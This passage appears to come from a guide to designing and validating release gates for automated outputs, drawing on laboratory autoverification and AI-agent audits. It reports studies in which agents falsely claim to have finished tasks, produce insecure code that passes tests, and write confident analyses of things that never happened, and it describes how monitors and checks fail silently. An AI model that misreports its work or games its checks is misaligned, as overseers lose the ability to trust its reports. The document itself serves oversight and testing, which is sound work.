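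| Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions | Sessions flagged by a safety pipeline | None of these |

None of these is a released-output error rate. The last one looks like it, but it covers only flagged sessions.

A miss rate alone doesn't give the error rate among released outputs, because that also depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful. Suppose a gate misses 11% of dangerous commands and blocks few safe ones. If 1 in 100 of the agent's commands is dangerous, about 11 in every 10,000 released commands will be dangerous. If 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, about 11 in every million released commands will be. Planting a known number of dangerous commands lets experimenters measure the miss rate, but it doesn't show how common such commands are in normal use.

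An organisation can measure the missing rate by checking a random sample of its agent's past actions. Suppose the online shop's agent issues 50,000 refunds a year without review, each worth at most $80. An employee checks a random 299 of them against the carrier's records and the customer's messages and finds no errors. The shop can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, which means fewer than 500 wrong refunds that year, costing less than $40,000. At five minutes per refund, the check takes about 25 hours. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 50 wrong refunds costing at most $4,000, takes 2,995 checks with no errors found, or about 250 hours. The shop may reasonably decide that the lower limit isn't worth the extra 225 hours.

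The sample has to cover the whole year. If the shop draws all 299 refunds in its sample from January and replaces the model behind its agent in March, the result applies only to January. Laboratories have the same problem when they change an analyser or a reagent. A five-day trial like the one in Beijing can easily miss a fault that appears only after such a change.

Sampling can't provide much assurance about harms that are very rare and very severe. To rule out an error rate of one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million checks without an error, which is 60 years of refunds. For an action that could ruin the business if it went wrong even once, such as moving the company's reserves to a new bank account, no sample the shop could realistically check would be large enough to justify release without review. The shop should hold those actions for human review, even if it has found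 no errors in its refunds.

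## Testing release rules before and after they go live

Release rules can fail in two ways. The software may not run a rule as its author intended, or it may run every rule correctly while the rules miss something a reviewer would have noticed. KingMed, the company whose 3.5 million reports drew no complaints, tests for these faults separately. *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. KingMed's staff have written more than 25,000 rules, and its gate releases about 80,000 reports a day.

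KingMed checks each rule first because that makes later disagreements easier to explain. If a reviewer rejects a report that the gate would release, the cause could be a typing mistake, a software bug or a missing rule. Once staff have confirmed that each rule runs properly, the most likely explanation is a missing rule or a badly chosen limit.

### Does each rule do what its author meant?

A new rule at KingMed starts with the label "pending verification". When it applies to a report, the screen shows the rule's verdict in purple and prompts the technician to check it. For example, one rule holds C-reactive protein results of 5 mg/L or more. If a patient's result is 1.8, the technician confirms that the rule let it pass, and the system marks the rule as verified. If the verdict is wrong, the technician deletes the rule and writes a new one, because the system doesn't allow edits to existing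 rules.

Jin and colleagues report on 833 rules for 30 tests. Of the 833 rules, 782 passed and staff deleted the other 51, or 6.1% (the paper misprints this as 0.06%).

| Cause of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 63.3% | Wrong letter case in the rule's text, so the rule never raised a warning |
| Special report format | 24.9% | Pathology diagnoses appear in a separate interface and needed extra code |
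| Error in the program | 8.4% | The delta check didn't work on types of human papillomavirus (HPV) |
| Software compatibility | 3.4% | A script that compared numbers had a precision problem |

A rule with the wrong letter case is hard to notice because it behaves like a rule that no result has triggered yet. KingMed's check reveals the mistake only if a technician sees a result that should have triggered the rule. Staff made 3,814 checks, fewer than five per rule on average. Those may be enough to find a rule that doesn't run, but they could easily miss one that holds results above 5 instead of results of 5 or more.

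Simulated results are better for finding mistakes like that. In 2025, Rimac and colleagues recommended that laboratories test values below, at and above every limit, and compare the gate's decisions with the expected ones. They also recommended testing absurd values, missing results, analyser error codes and cases that break several rules at once. If the rules run in middleware, staff must make sure the LIS doesn't release anything during the test. Çinpolat's laboratory also used real samples that were difficult to measure. When it had no suitable sample, it made one by adding an interfering substance or more of the substance being measured.

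### Do the rules cover what a reviewer would notice?

Simulated cases test only the rules already written. To find missing rules, KingMed compares the gate's decisions with reviewers' decisions on real reports. The gate marks a report green if it passes every rule and red if it doesn't, and a person reviews it either way. If the reviewer changes the report, the system prompts them for a reason, which can be that a rule ran wrongly, a limit was unsuitable, a new rule was needed, the gate had already flagged the problem, or the change had nothing to do with the gate.

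The rules for 24 of the 30 tests passed this comparison easily. The other six needed changes.

| Test | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| HPV genotyping | The rules didn't consider the patient's cervical cell results |
| Urea | The limits were too wide |
| Albumin | The rules didn't specify which measuring system they applied to |
| Complete blood count | The rules checked only for earlier results from the same day |
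| Hepatitis B | The rules didn't cover every combination of the five markers |
| Cortisol | No rule checked the sampling time, although cortisol varies over the day |

Reviewers gave 47 reasons for their changes. In 18 cases they wanted a new rule, and in 15 a different limit. None of the changes was due to a rule running incorrectly, which suggests that the earlier checks had removed most such faults.

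The comparison can also identify rules that are too strict. In Miler and colleagues' study, the specialists disagreed with 45 of the gate's releases and 2,057 of its holds. Most of the disagreements involved delta checks and limits based on patients' median values.

### The agreement counter

KingMed uses the comparison to decide when automatic release can begin:

1. The laboratory sets a target for each test, such as 3,000 or 5,000 reports, depending on how complicated the review is.
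2. A person reviews every report, including the green ones.
3. If the person issues a green report unchanged, the count rises by one.
4. If the person changes a green report and attributes the change to the rules, the count for the affected tests returns to zero. If automatic release has already begun for those tests, it stops.
5. Once every test on a green report has passed its target, the system releases the report without review.

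A correction resets the count, so the agreements must be consecutive. By the calculation in the previous section, 3,000 in a row would rule out a correction rate above about 0.1%, but only if the laboratory gets there on its first attempt. If reviewers corrected 1 green report in 1,000 and the laboratory restarted the count each time without fixing anything, the count would still reach 3,000 after about 19,000 reports on average. The reset therefore does little unless staff also fix the rules, as KingMed's procedure requires.

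The count can also rise because reviewers are inattentive. KingMed's reviewers see the green mark before they decide, so a tired technician who trusts the mark adds one to the count with every click. A reviewer can also keep the count intact by attributing a change to something other than the rules.

Hiding the gate's verdict until the reviewer has decided would make the reviewer's agreement better evidence that the verdict is right. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system that does this when grading agents' conversations. A model and a person label each sampled conversation independently. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the model's reasoning, and makes the final decision. Senior annotators then audit a sample of those decisions. The system measures quality and doesn't gate actions, but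 an organisation could use the same procedure to test a gate. However, if the model and the first reviewer make the same mistake, it becomes the final label.

KingMed's method saves time. For hepatitis B, Jin and colleagues estimate that the work, from writing 65 rules to completing 3,000 reports, took 275 hours, compared with 452 by the manual method. Using software to record the comparisons accounted for 100 of the 177 hours saved. Staff spent 240 hours reviewing reports under either method.

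### How much testing is enough?

The Chinese health standard WS/T 616-2018 sets minimums for this testing. According to Jin and colleagues, a laboratory must test every type of test and sample that the gate handles. The first validation must last at least three months "and/or" cover 50,000 reports. Each year afterward, the laboratory must recheck the gate for at least 10 working days "and/or" 5,000 reports. The wording leaves it unclear whether a laboratory must meet both minimums or only one.

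KingMed's target of 3,000 is much lower than 50,000, but it applies to individual tests. The whole study covered 926,195 reports.

Rimac and colleagues don't give a minimum number of reports, but they recommend that the laboratory set its criteria before testing and have its manager approve the results. The laboratory should recheck the gate at least once a year, and whenever the rules or the measurement process change. Yearly rechecks are especially important for a system like KingMed's, because nobody routinely reviews the green reports once automatic release begins, so there are few corrections to reset the counter.

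### How a Turkish laboratory caught its over-wide limits

Çinpolat's laboratory tested its gate in a *shadow run*, in which the gate runs but people still review every result. The middleware added a comment beside each result, stating whether the gate would release it and, if not, which rule the result had broken. The validation took about six months and covered roughly 1.3 million results.

Staff discovered through the shadow run that the electrolyte limits described earlier were too wide. Simulated values on either side of the limits would have given the expected answers, because the gate was applying the limits correctly.

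The earlier potassium limits could let a wrong result through. Suppose a patient's potassium is steady at 4.9 mmol/L, but drift makes the analyser read 5.3. The change is about 8%, well within the laboratory's delta limit of 14.4%. The reading would fail the reference limit of 5.1, but it passes the widened upper limit of 5.4, so the gate would release it without human review.

Returning to the reference range solved only part of the problem, because a reading that drifts from 4.4 to 4.8 still passes. Çinpolat acknowledges that the gate had no real-time check on patient results as a group, which might detect such a drift. The laboratory could also have tested the gate for this weakness in advance by adding small errors to past results. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend this kind of stress test for AI models that use laboratory measurements.

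Staff didn't compare their decisions with the gate's for every sample, so Çinpolat couldn't calculate rates of false release or false hold. The shadow run found one serious fault, but there is no way to tell how many others it missed.

The laboratory then introduced automatic release one test at a time between February and May 2023. If a test had a consistency check, the laboratory validated all the related tests before introducing automatic release for it, because an error in one could affect the decision about another.

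### Planted faults and shadow runs for agents

The online shop could test its refund agent's gate in the same order. In a copy of its systems, it would submit refunds of $79.99, $80.00 and $80.01 and check that the gate holds only the last. It would also try two $75 refunds on one $150 order, a refund with no currency, and a refund to an account with an open fraud case.

The shop should take particular care with rules that hold an action when they find a match, because a mistake in one can go unnoticed. If the fraud system records "OPEN" but the fraud rule looks for "open", the gate would release refunds to suspicious accounts, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. A planted fraud case would reveal the mistake immediately. Staff would soon notice a similar mismatch in the process rule, because if it looked for "damaged" when the carrier's system records "DAMAGED", the gate would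 hold every refund for a damaged parcel.

Jarmak also recommends disabling each part of the gate in turn, in an isolated environment, to check that the action still can't run. One of Jarmak's own checks was meant to stop an agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault. The check stopped working when a program it depended on was missing. The shop's gate should hold a refund when it can't reach the fraud system.

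Passing these tests doesn't show how the gate will perform in ordinary use. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a blood-tube sorting robot that detected every planted error in a trial of 1,000 tubes. They caution against expecting the same performance in routine work, because the trial used seven predefined scenarios rather than the natural mix of errors.

A shadow run tests the gate on that natural mix. The gate would record a result for each refund the agent proposes, and an employee would decide on the refund without seeing that result. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend the same approach, which they call silent deployment, for machine-learning systems in laboratories.

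However, shadow runs are less complete for agents than for laboratories, because rejecting an agent's action can change what it does next, while reviewing a potassium result doesn't change the measurement. If an employee refuses a refund, the agent might offer a replacement instead, and the shop won't learn what would have happened after an approved refund. The shop would need separate tests for sequences of actions.

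### Earning release one class at a time

Jarmak recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely replace credentials. Each record should include proposals that people rejected or never answered, as well as those they approved, and should count corrections separately. If a reviewer approves every database query only after fixing its time range, the approval rate is 100%, but every query would have been wrong without review.

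In Jarmak's setup, the agent may restart services without asking, but it needs confirmation each time it deletes a branch or overwrites a repository's history. Commands that change anything run only as a trial unless someone adds a flag. Jarmak presents these as design examples and has no evidence that the same classes would suit other systems.

Nobody has established how good a record should be before release begins. Jarmak cites a 2026 article by Bala Priya C that proposes waiting until reviewers approve roughly 95% of outputs without changes, but Jarmak points out that no measurements support this threshold. At a shop that makes 50,000 refunds a year, it could allow 2,500 refunds a year that an employee would have changed. KingMed's target of 3,000 consecutive agreements is much stricter, but the shop could reach it in about 22 days if nobody corrected a refund.

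The stricter target is impractical for rare actions. If the agent sends ten replacements a week, 3,000 agreements would take almost six years. Jarmak concludes that some actions can't qualify for automatic release based on local experience, even with a perfect record. Jarmak recommends always requiring human approval for irreversible actions that could do widespread harm.

### When the model, prompt or tools change

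Jarmak advises reconsidering release after a change to an agent's model, prompts or harness. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad warn that commercial providers may update a model in ways that change its answers to identical inputs. They recommend that laboratories record which version they validated and reassess the model after any substantial update.

An unchanged model can start making errors when something else changes. In a podcast from the College of American Pathologists, Richard Davis describes an infant whose blood count showed no neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacterial infection. This can indicate leukaemia or bone marrow failure. The next morning, the count was normal. The stain used on the blood smears had recently been reformulated, and the analyser's AI had mistaken neutrophils for another kind of white cell. The shop could have a similar problem if its carrier changed the meaning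 of a delivery status, so it should retest the gate after changes to outside tools as well as its own.

Restarting the whole count after every change would take a long time. If the shop replaced its model every month and needed 22 days of agreements each time, it could release refunds automatically for only about eight days a month. A faster approach would be to rerun all the planted faults, test the new model on several thousand past cases in a copy of the system, and then do a shorter shadow run. But the past cases are useful only if their recorded decisions are correct.

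### Retraining a gate on its own decisions

Those recorded decisions may reflect the gate's own mistakes. If reviewers see a model's answer and accept it, the answer becomes part of the data used to train and test the next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of how predictions change the things they predict, calls this a model feedback loop.

*AI-Augmented Kidney Stone Composition Analysis with Auto-Release* (Day, Rokke and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory medicine system that handled 44,830 kidney stones in six months. It released about 18,600 of the results without a second human review, and incorrect results fell by an apparent 40% compared with the same months a year earlier. According to Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, Day and other researchers later found a label-feedback loop while retraining an AI system in clinical use. The system had influenced people's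 classifications, which then became training data and affected how well the updated version appeared to perform.

Using reviewers' decisions to compare models can be misleading. Suppose a model gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong. Reviewers see its answers, correct 50 of the mistakes and accept the other 150. The laboratory then uses their decisions to compare this model with a new one that gets every case right.

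| Model | Actual errors | Apparent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| New | 0 | 150 (1.5%) |

The new model is perfect but appears to make three times as many errors as the old one. If the laboratory trained a model on these records, the model would also learn the 150 accepted mistakes.

Automatic release creates another gap, because people review only the outputs the gate holds. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a similar problem with bail, where courts can observe whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. A release gate instead lacks human decisions on the cases it releases. If the shop retrained its gate only on held refunds, the gate would learn from refunds that already looked suspicious and never from the faulty ones it had released.

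Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest that evaluating later versions may require independent data reviewed by people. The shop could extend its random checks to 1 refund in 50, whether released or held, and have the employee judge each one without seeing the agent's recommendation or the gate's decision. Checking 1,000 refunds a year would take about 83 hours. The shop should keep these cases out of the training data so it can use them to test each new version.

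## Silent failures and what audits found

The tests in the previous section show whether a gate works when it is tested, but it can break later. A *silent failure* is a failure during which every automatic indicator still looks normal. It differs from an ordinary escaped error, which is a single faulty output that gets through a gate working as designed.

Suppose a gate holds potassium results when the haemolysis index exceeds 50. A sample with an index of 45 may still contain enough leaked potassium to mislead a doctor, and the gate's miss rate already includes such cases. But if the haemolysis sensor sticks at 20, the gate releases every haemolysed sample. The rules still run, no error code appears, and the release rate looks slightly better than usual. The miss rate the laboratory measured before the sensor stuck no longer applies.

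### One fault, many patients

In one year, the Mayo Clinic's central laboratory issued more than 5.5 million results and recorded 2,053 events, meaning errors or planned actions that staff didn't complete as intended (Ford, 2013). The laboratory had to revise results after 693 of these events, and 15 of them affected more than 20 patients each.

Nikola Baumann, who helped run the laboratory, told Fantz in *Large-Scale Testing Errors* that staff had detected and corrected most of the 15 errors in real time. Other errors can last from days to several years. Baumann also warned that the laboratories with the lowest error rates may simply be the worst at detecting errors.

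One of Mayo's errors was discovered because a junior doctor asked a question. A patient's chloride reading was very high, but the other electrolyte results didn't fit. Staff repeated the test and got the same result. The hospital's central laboratory, which used a different analyser, reported normal chloride. A common over-the-counter medicine was interfering with the first analyser, although the manufacturer's leaflet listed no significant interference from the drug. Repeating a test helps with random errors, but here the repeat contained the same error.

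Mayo then used a consistency check to catch false chloride readings. The anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, is normally positive. With sodium at 140, bicarbonate at 24 and chloride at 104, the gap is 12. If interference pushes the chloride reading to 125, the gap falls to −9, which is physiologically improbable. The laboratory sent samples with high chloride or a low or negative gap to the central laboratory for confirmation.

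A smaller error can leave every result plausible. In April 2024, the UK's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, received the first report that an analyser made by Trinity Biotech was reading HbA1c too high. Doctors commonly diagnose diabetes at 6.5%, so a reading of 6.6% instead of 6.3% can change a diagnosis. Neither value is unusual, and a rise of 0.3 points would pass both delta limits that Gao and colleagues compared. According to MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), some patients were wrongly diagnosed with diabetes or prediabetes. Hospitals and external quality schemes noticed the problem through disagreements between analysers, calibration problems, external quality-control samples, and patients' results over time. The Independent's *Error means 55,000 patients require diabetes retests after potential misdiagnoses* reports that at least 55,000 tests need to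 be rerun.

Rules for single results are even less useful when a test has only two outcomes. In September and October 2021, Immensa's private COVID-19 laboratory in Wolverhampton reported tens of thousands of positive samples as negative. Staff had set the wrong threshold for a positive result, according to the UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. UKHSA first estimated about 43,000 false negatives, roughly a tenth of the laboratory's tests. Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting* gives a later estimate of 39,000. No limit check could have held these results, because a negative is always plausible.

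The evidence was in a daily email that listed each laboratory's turnaround time, share of void tests and share of positive tests, but the commentary covered only the first two. On most days, fewer than 1% of Immensa's tests were positive, but the monitoring team didn't follow that figure closely because it varied with the mix of samples. The first recorded complaint came on 8 September, from people who had tested positive at home and then negative in the laboratory. Investigators mostly doubted the home tests. On 7 October, analysts showed that the conflicting results clustered in a few regions, and five days later UKHSA traced them to Immensa and suspended its testing. UKHSA (2022) reports that staff now monitor laboratory performance daily and look for unexplained differences in positivity rates.

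### Twenty-two incidents in one agent system

Records of silent failures in AI agents are newer and cover far fewer systems. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the most detailed. It audits a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 governance checks, which compare its code and settings with how its operators say it should work.

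Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while all automatic indicators stayed green. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. The causes could be simple, as in four of these incidents.

| What failed | Silent for | Why no alarm went off |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the user | 13 hours | The agent saved notes in a file that doubles as a control file. This made the model answer every message with a status marker, which the messaging software deletes. |
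| A filter that relied on a registry file | 5 days | The code searched the wrong folders, and its tests used the same wrong folder layout. |
| The monitoring script | 7 days | It crashed on a malformed character, and nothing monitored the script itself. |
| Backups to an external drive | 60 days | The operating system blocked the backup program. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the system recorded their empty output as normal. |

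Some failures produced false content instead of missing content. In one case, a nightly job asked a model to find connections among the owner's notes. A malformed character cut a request short, the server returned an error, and the job's logging put the error message where the findings should have gone. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest. A release rule that checked only length, format and spelling would have passed it.

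A person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu's tests discovered almost none, partly because the collection includes only incidents in which the indicators stayed green, which leaves out every failure that a test caught in time. These incidents show that reading the output found faults that thousands of checks had missed, but not that reading finds more faults overall.

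The same selection affects Wu's review of the governance checks. For the first 15 incidents, Wu asked whether the existing checks could have prevented the failure. They had prevented none, though they gave a partial warning of two. That result was almost inevitable, since a failure that the checks prevented would not have become an incident. The more informative finding is that in 12 of the 15 incidents, nobody had thought to check for that kind of failure.

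Wu then judged that the checks added after the incidents would fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 (87%) from recurring. To test the defences, the operators planted 16 faults, 10 of which repeated known incidents. The system missed some at first and caught all 16 after the operators added more checks. Laboratories also develop rules in response to known problems. Mayo could watch for negative anion gaps only after it knew about the chloride problem.

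The audit covers one system over eight weeks. Wu operates the system with Claude, Anthropic's model, which also helped write the incident reports and the paper. No independent person classified the incidents. Wu acknowledges that the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The audit may also omit the longest failures, because it could not include any that were still silent when it ended.

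### Agents that report success after failing

An agent's own report is one of the indicators that can look normal when a task has failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task but the system's records show that it hasn't. Part of the evidence comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Software tests check each app's database after the agent finishes, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

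Advani analysed two agent designs that end by reporting either success or failure. The other two designs in the data always reported success when they finished, so their reports gave no information about whether a run had succeeded. This table is derived from the published counts for the first two designs and omits runs that ended without a report.

| | Agent reported success | Agent reported failure | Total |
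|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 589 | 0 | 589 |
| Task not completed | 1,425 | 454 | 1,879 |
| Total | 2,014 | 454 | 2,468 |

The agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. A gate that released every output reported as a success would have missed all of those failures, so its miss rate would also have been 75.8%. Its released-output error rate would have been 71%, because 1,425 of the 2,014 success reports were false.

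These agents used older models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which failed most of the tasks. The study's other benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and used newer models, which failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. At least 616 of those failures ended with a false claim of success. The share of failures with such a claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. That is far below 71%, mainly because the newer agents failed less often.

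In tau2-bench, false success accounted for nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the phone. This may be because a customer who can see that the phone still doesn't work stops the agent from closing the case. But only the telecom tasks worked this way, and they differed from the others in many respects, so the cause is uncertain.

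Advani also asked five language models to read finished runs and judge whether the agent had completed the task. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.64, and adding the full task specification didn't improve that score.

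The judges apparently relied on how the agent's final message sounded. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs where the agent admitted a problem. This cue helps judges detect failures the agent admits but not false successes, because "your refund has been processed" reads the same whether or not the refund was issued.

A much simpler program did better. It counted words and pairs of words in each run and learned from labelled examples which ones were more common in false successes. It scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, so a shop would need examples from its own cases.

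Two of Advani's other comparisons make the judges look worse than the evidence supports. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the simple program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs used to test the program and nearly half of those used to test the judge. Flagging 10% of the judge's runs could therefore catch at most about 21% of the false successes among them.

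On AppWorld, the simple program used the sequence of requests that the agent sent to the apps. False successes tended to contain many requests that read data and few that changed anything. The program scored 0.95 and the best judge scored 0.54, but this test compared false successes with admitted failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same answer and scored 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show how well either method separates false successes from real successes.

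### Insecure code that passes its tests

A passing test can be as misleading as an agent's report. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security tasks. Of 1,030 valid runs, 170 produced code that passed the available tests but was insecure. The agent left out a necessary protection in 82 of these runs, introduced a new weakness in 52, and provided incomplete protection in 36.

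In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built a system command from user input, which let an attacker insert commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Some frameworks used a copy of the model as a reviewer, but it missed the confirmed faults. In a file-access task, the planning agent wrote a plan that didn't restrict users to a safe folder, and the coding agent followed it. The reviewing agent approved the code after checking that it had the right functions.

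Bai and colleagues call each insecure patch a silent failure, but each is closer to an ordinary escaped error, since the tests ran as intended. But many of the errors shared a cause that running the same tests more often would never have revealed. A release criterion for such code needs to include tests that attempt an attack.

The 170 cases don't give a general error rate for coding agents, because the researchers chose tasks to find varied kinds of failure and used one small, older model. Automated tools flagged 252 suspicious patches. One researcher reviewed these, and a second checked a sample of 35. The count of 170 therefore leaves out any insecure patch that the tools didn't flag.

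### What three AI scribes got wrong

A silent failure in a clinical note can be a fluent sentence about something that never happened. For their census, Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. A panel of models confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of them. No clinician had corrected the notes, so this is the error rate before any release check.

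Some errors came from the setup: the scribes had no patient records and often filled gaps with invented names, sexes or dates. Excluding those inventions, 24.8% of the notes had an error. Other errors would be serious in any setting. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who trusted the note might withhold aspirin from a patient with a heart problem. Two products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

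Two clinicians checked random samples of the confirmed errors, along with 13 suspected errors that the panel had rejected, without knowing the panel's decisions. One, a study author, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, upheld all 12. The clinicians also judged the 13 that the panel had rejected to be genuine. Either nearly everything in the samples was a real error, or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error, and the study can't establish which. Between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on how strict the reviewing model's standard was.

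### Checking the world instead of the report

These audits suggest that a release criterion should depend on records the agent can't create or change. The online shop's rule for messages already works this way. If the agent writes "Your $40 refund is on its way" and the payment service has no record of that refund, the gate holds the message, however convincing it sounds.

A status field isn't enough if the agent or its software fills it in. One of Wu's weekly jobs wrote in its status file that the model had run, even when the call to the model had failed. For weeks, the job sent leftover headings as if they were a review.

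If the booking system records which consultations took place by telephone, a gate for clinical notes could hold any telephone note that contains examination findings. It could also hold any note whose allergies or medicines conflict with the patient's record.

Checking the state of the world has limits. The payment record can show that a refund exists, but not that the customer deserved it. Some outputs also leave no change to check, such as an answer to a question about last month's sales. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions under three sets of instructions. It got 20 to 24 right each time, and 11 to 13 of those answers came from a query that failed the researchers' checks. A query with a missing filter can give the right total today and the wrong one after the next sale. The numbers are small, and the researchers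 compared each query with one reference solution, so they may have rejected some valid alternatives. Still, for this kind of output, a gate should examine the query that ran as well as the answer.

A gate also can't hold an output that never appears. One of Wu's analysis jobs passed all its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule. The shop could have the same problem if its agent closed cases without issuing refunds. To catch this, the shop could make a daily list of parcels returned more than three days ago that still have no refund, and send those cases to an employee.

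### Proving that each check can fire

For months, 67 of Wu's governance checks did nothing. Their code was in one field of a settings file, but the program that ran the checks read a field with a different name. The program got an empty string, ran it without an error, and recorded a pass. Like KingMed's rules with the wrong letter case, these checks looked the same as checks that had found no problems.

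Wu found the fault through what the paper calls sabotage validation. Before accepting a new check, the operators break the system in the way the check should detect, confirm that the check fires, and then undo the damage. One new check didn't fire, which led them to the other 67. The method also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

A check that crashes can be just as misleading. Wu's daily summary counted only checks with the result "fail", so it left out checks that stopped with an error and showed every rule as holding.

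The shop should keep planting faults after its gate goes live. Each morning, it could resubmit its planted fraud case through a test version of the payment service so that no money moves. If the gate releases the refund, the harness pauses all automatic refunds. The alarm should not depend on the system it monitors. Wu's messaging gateway once went down for nine hours without alerting anyone. A night-time filter silenced the alerts, another program only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway was working.

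The shop can also watch how often each rule fires. It makes about 137 refunds a day. If the limit rule normally holds 2% of them, it should fire about eight times in three days. The chance of three days without a hold would be about 0.03%, so that would justify an investigation. This check doesn't work for a rule that normally fires twice a year, which is why the shop also needs planted faults.

### Auditing released outputs at random

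Planted faults test only for problems someone has imagined, and most of the incidents Wu reviewed were of a kind nobody had imagined. People have to look at ordinary released outputs to find those. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the assistant's messages as a user would, with no coding allowed, and reports that this still finds more than the automated checks.

Laboratories can't rely on complaints to reveal errors, even when doctors notice them. Baumann told Fantz that a doctor who gets a strange result may repeat the test, get a sensible result, and never tell the laboratory.

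The earlier sample-size calculations were for measuring an error rate over a year, but silent failures also need to be detected quickly. Suppose the shop checks 1 refund in 50, or about 19 a week, and a fault begins to affect 10% of refunds. The chance that 29 checks all miss it is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the shop has about a 95% chance of finding the fault within 11 days. If the fault affects only 1% of refunds, a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 checks, or nearly four months. The checks should be spread evenly through the year, because a single yearly batch could leave a fault undetected for most of it.

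By the same calculation, a small audit might have exposed Immensa's error on the first day. The laboratory ran about 10,000 tests a day and reported about a tenth of them wrongly. If staff had sent 29 random samples to another laboratory that could detect the virus, they would have had a 95% chance of getting at least one conflicting result.

Those samples would have had to go to another laboratory, because Immensa would probably have repeated its own mistake, as Mayo's analyser did with chloride. For the same reason, the shop's employee should check refunds against the carrier's and payment service's records, not the agent's notes. The sample should also include refunds that nobody has flagged. The clinicians who checked the scribes' notes saw only suspected errors and accepted nearly all of them, so their answers give little evidence about the notes in which the panel had found nothing.

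## Releasing on a confidence score

A rule can hold an output only for a reason someone has thought of. Another kind of gate releases an output if its estimated chance of being right is high enough. That estimate is the *confidence score*, and the lowest score that allows release is the *confidence threshold*. The score can come from the agent itself or from a *verifier*, a separate model that grades the agent's work. In principle, one threshold can cover outputs for which rules are hard to write, such as answers to questions about a financial report.

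### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a review costs the online shop $2 and a wrong refund costs it $50. If a refund has a chance p of being right, releasing it without review costs (1 − p) × $50 on average. Holding it costs $2 whatever the value of p. Release is cheaper when (1 − p) × 50 is less than 2, which means when p is above 0.96. In general, the threshold τ is:

τ = 1 − (cost of review) / (cost of an error)

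*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided the scores are accurate. It also proves that a constant bias in the scores raises the cost, and that the cost rises with the size of the bias. If the agent overstates its chance of being right by 0.05, refunds with a true chance of only 0.91 score 0.96 and go out without review. Each of those costs the shop $4.50 on average, more than twice the price of a review. If the agent understates its chance by 0.05, even a refund that is certain to be right scores only 0.95, so the gate holds every refund.

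The idea comes from Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input. Researchers call this the *reject option*. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule in its modern form. If declining costs a fraction λ of what an error costs, the system should answer only when its most probable answer has a probability of at least 1 − λ. With λ = 2/50, this gives the shop's threshold of 0.96.

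An error in the score changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. However, *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

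The formula also assumes that a review finds every error. If the reviewer finds only a share d of them, a review saves d × (1 − p) × $50 on average, and the threshold becomes 1 − 2/(50d). If the reviewer finds half the errors, the threshold is 0.92. At 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, it would be 0.71. The threshold falls because review catches fewer errors, not because the outputs are safer.

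### How accurate agents' own scores are

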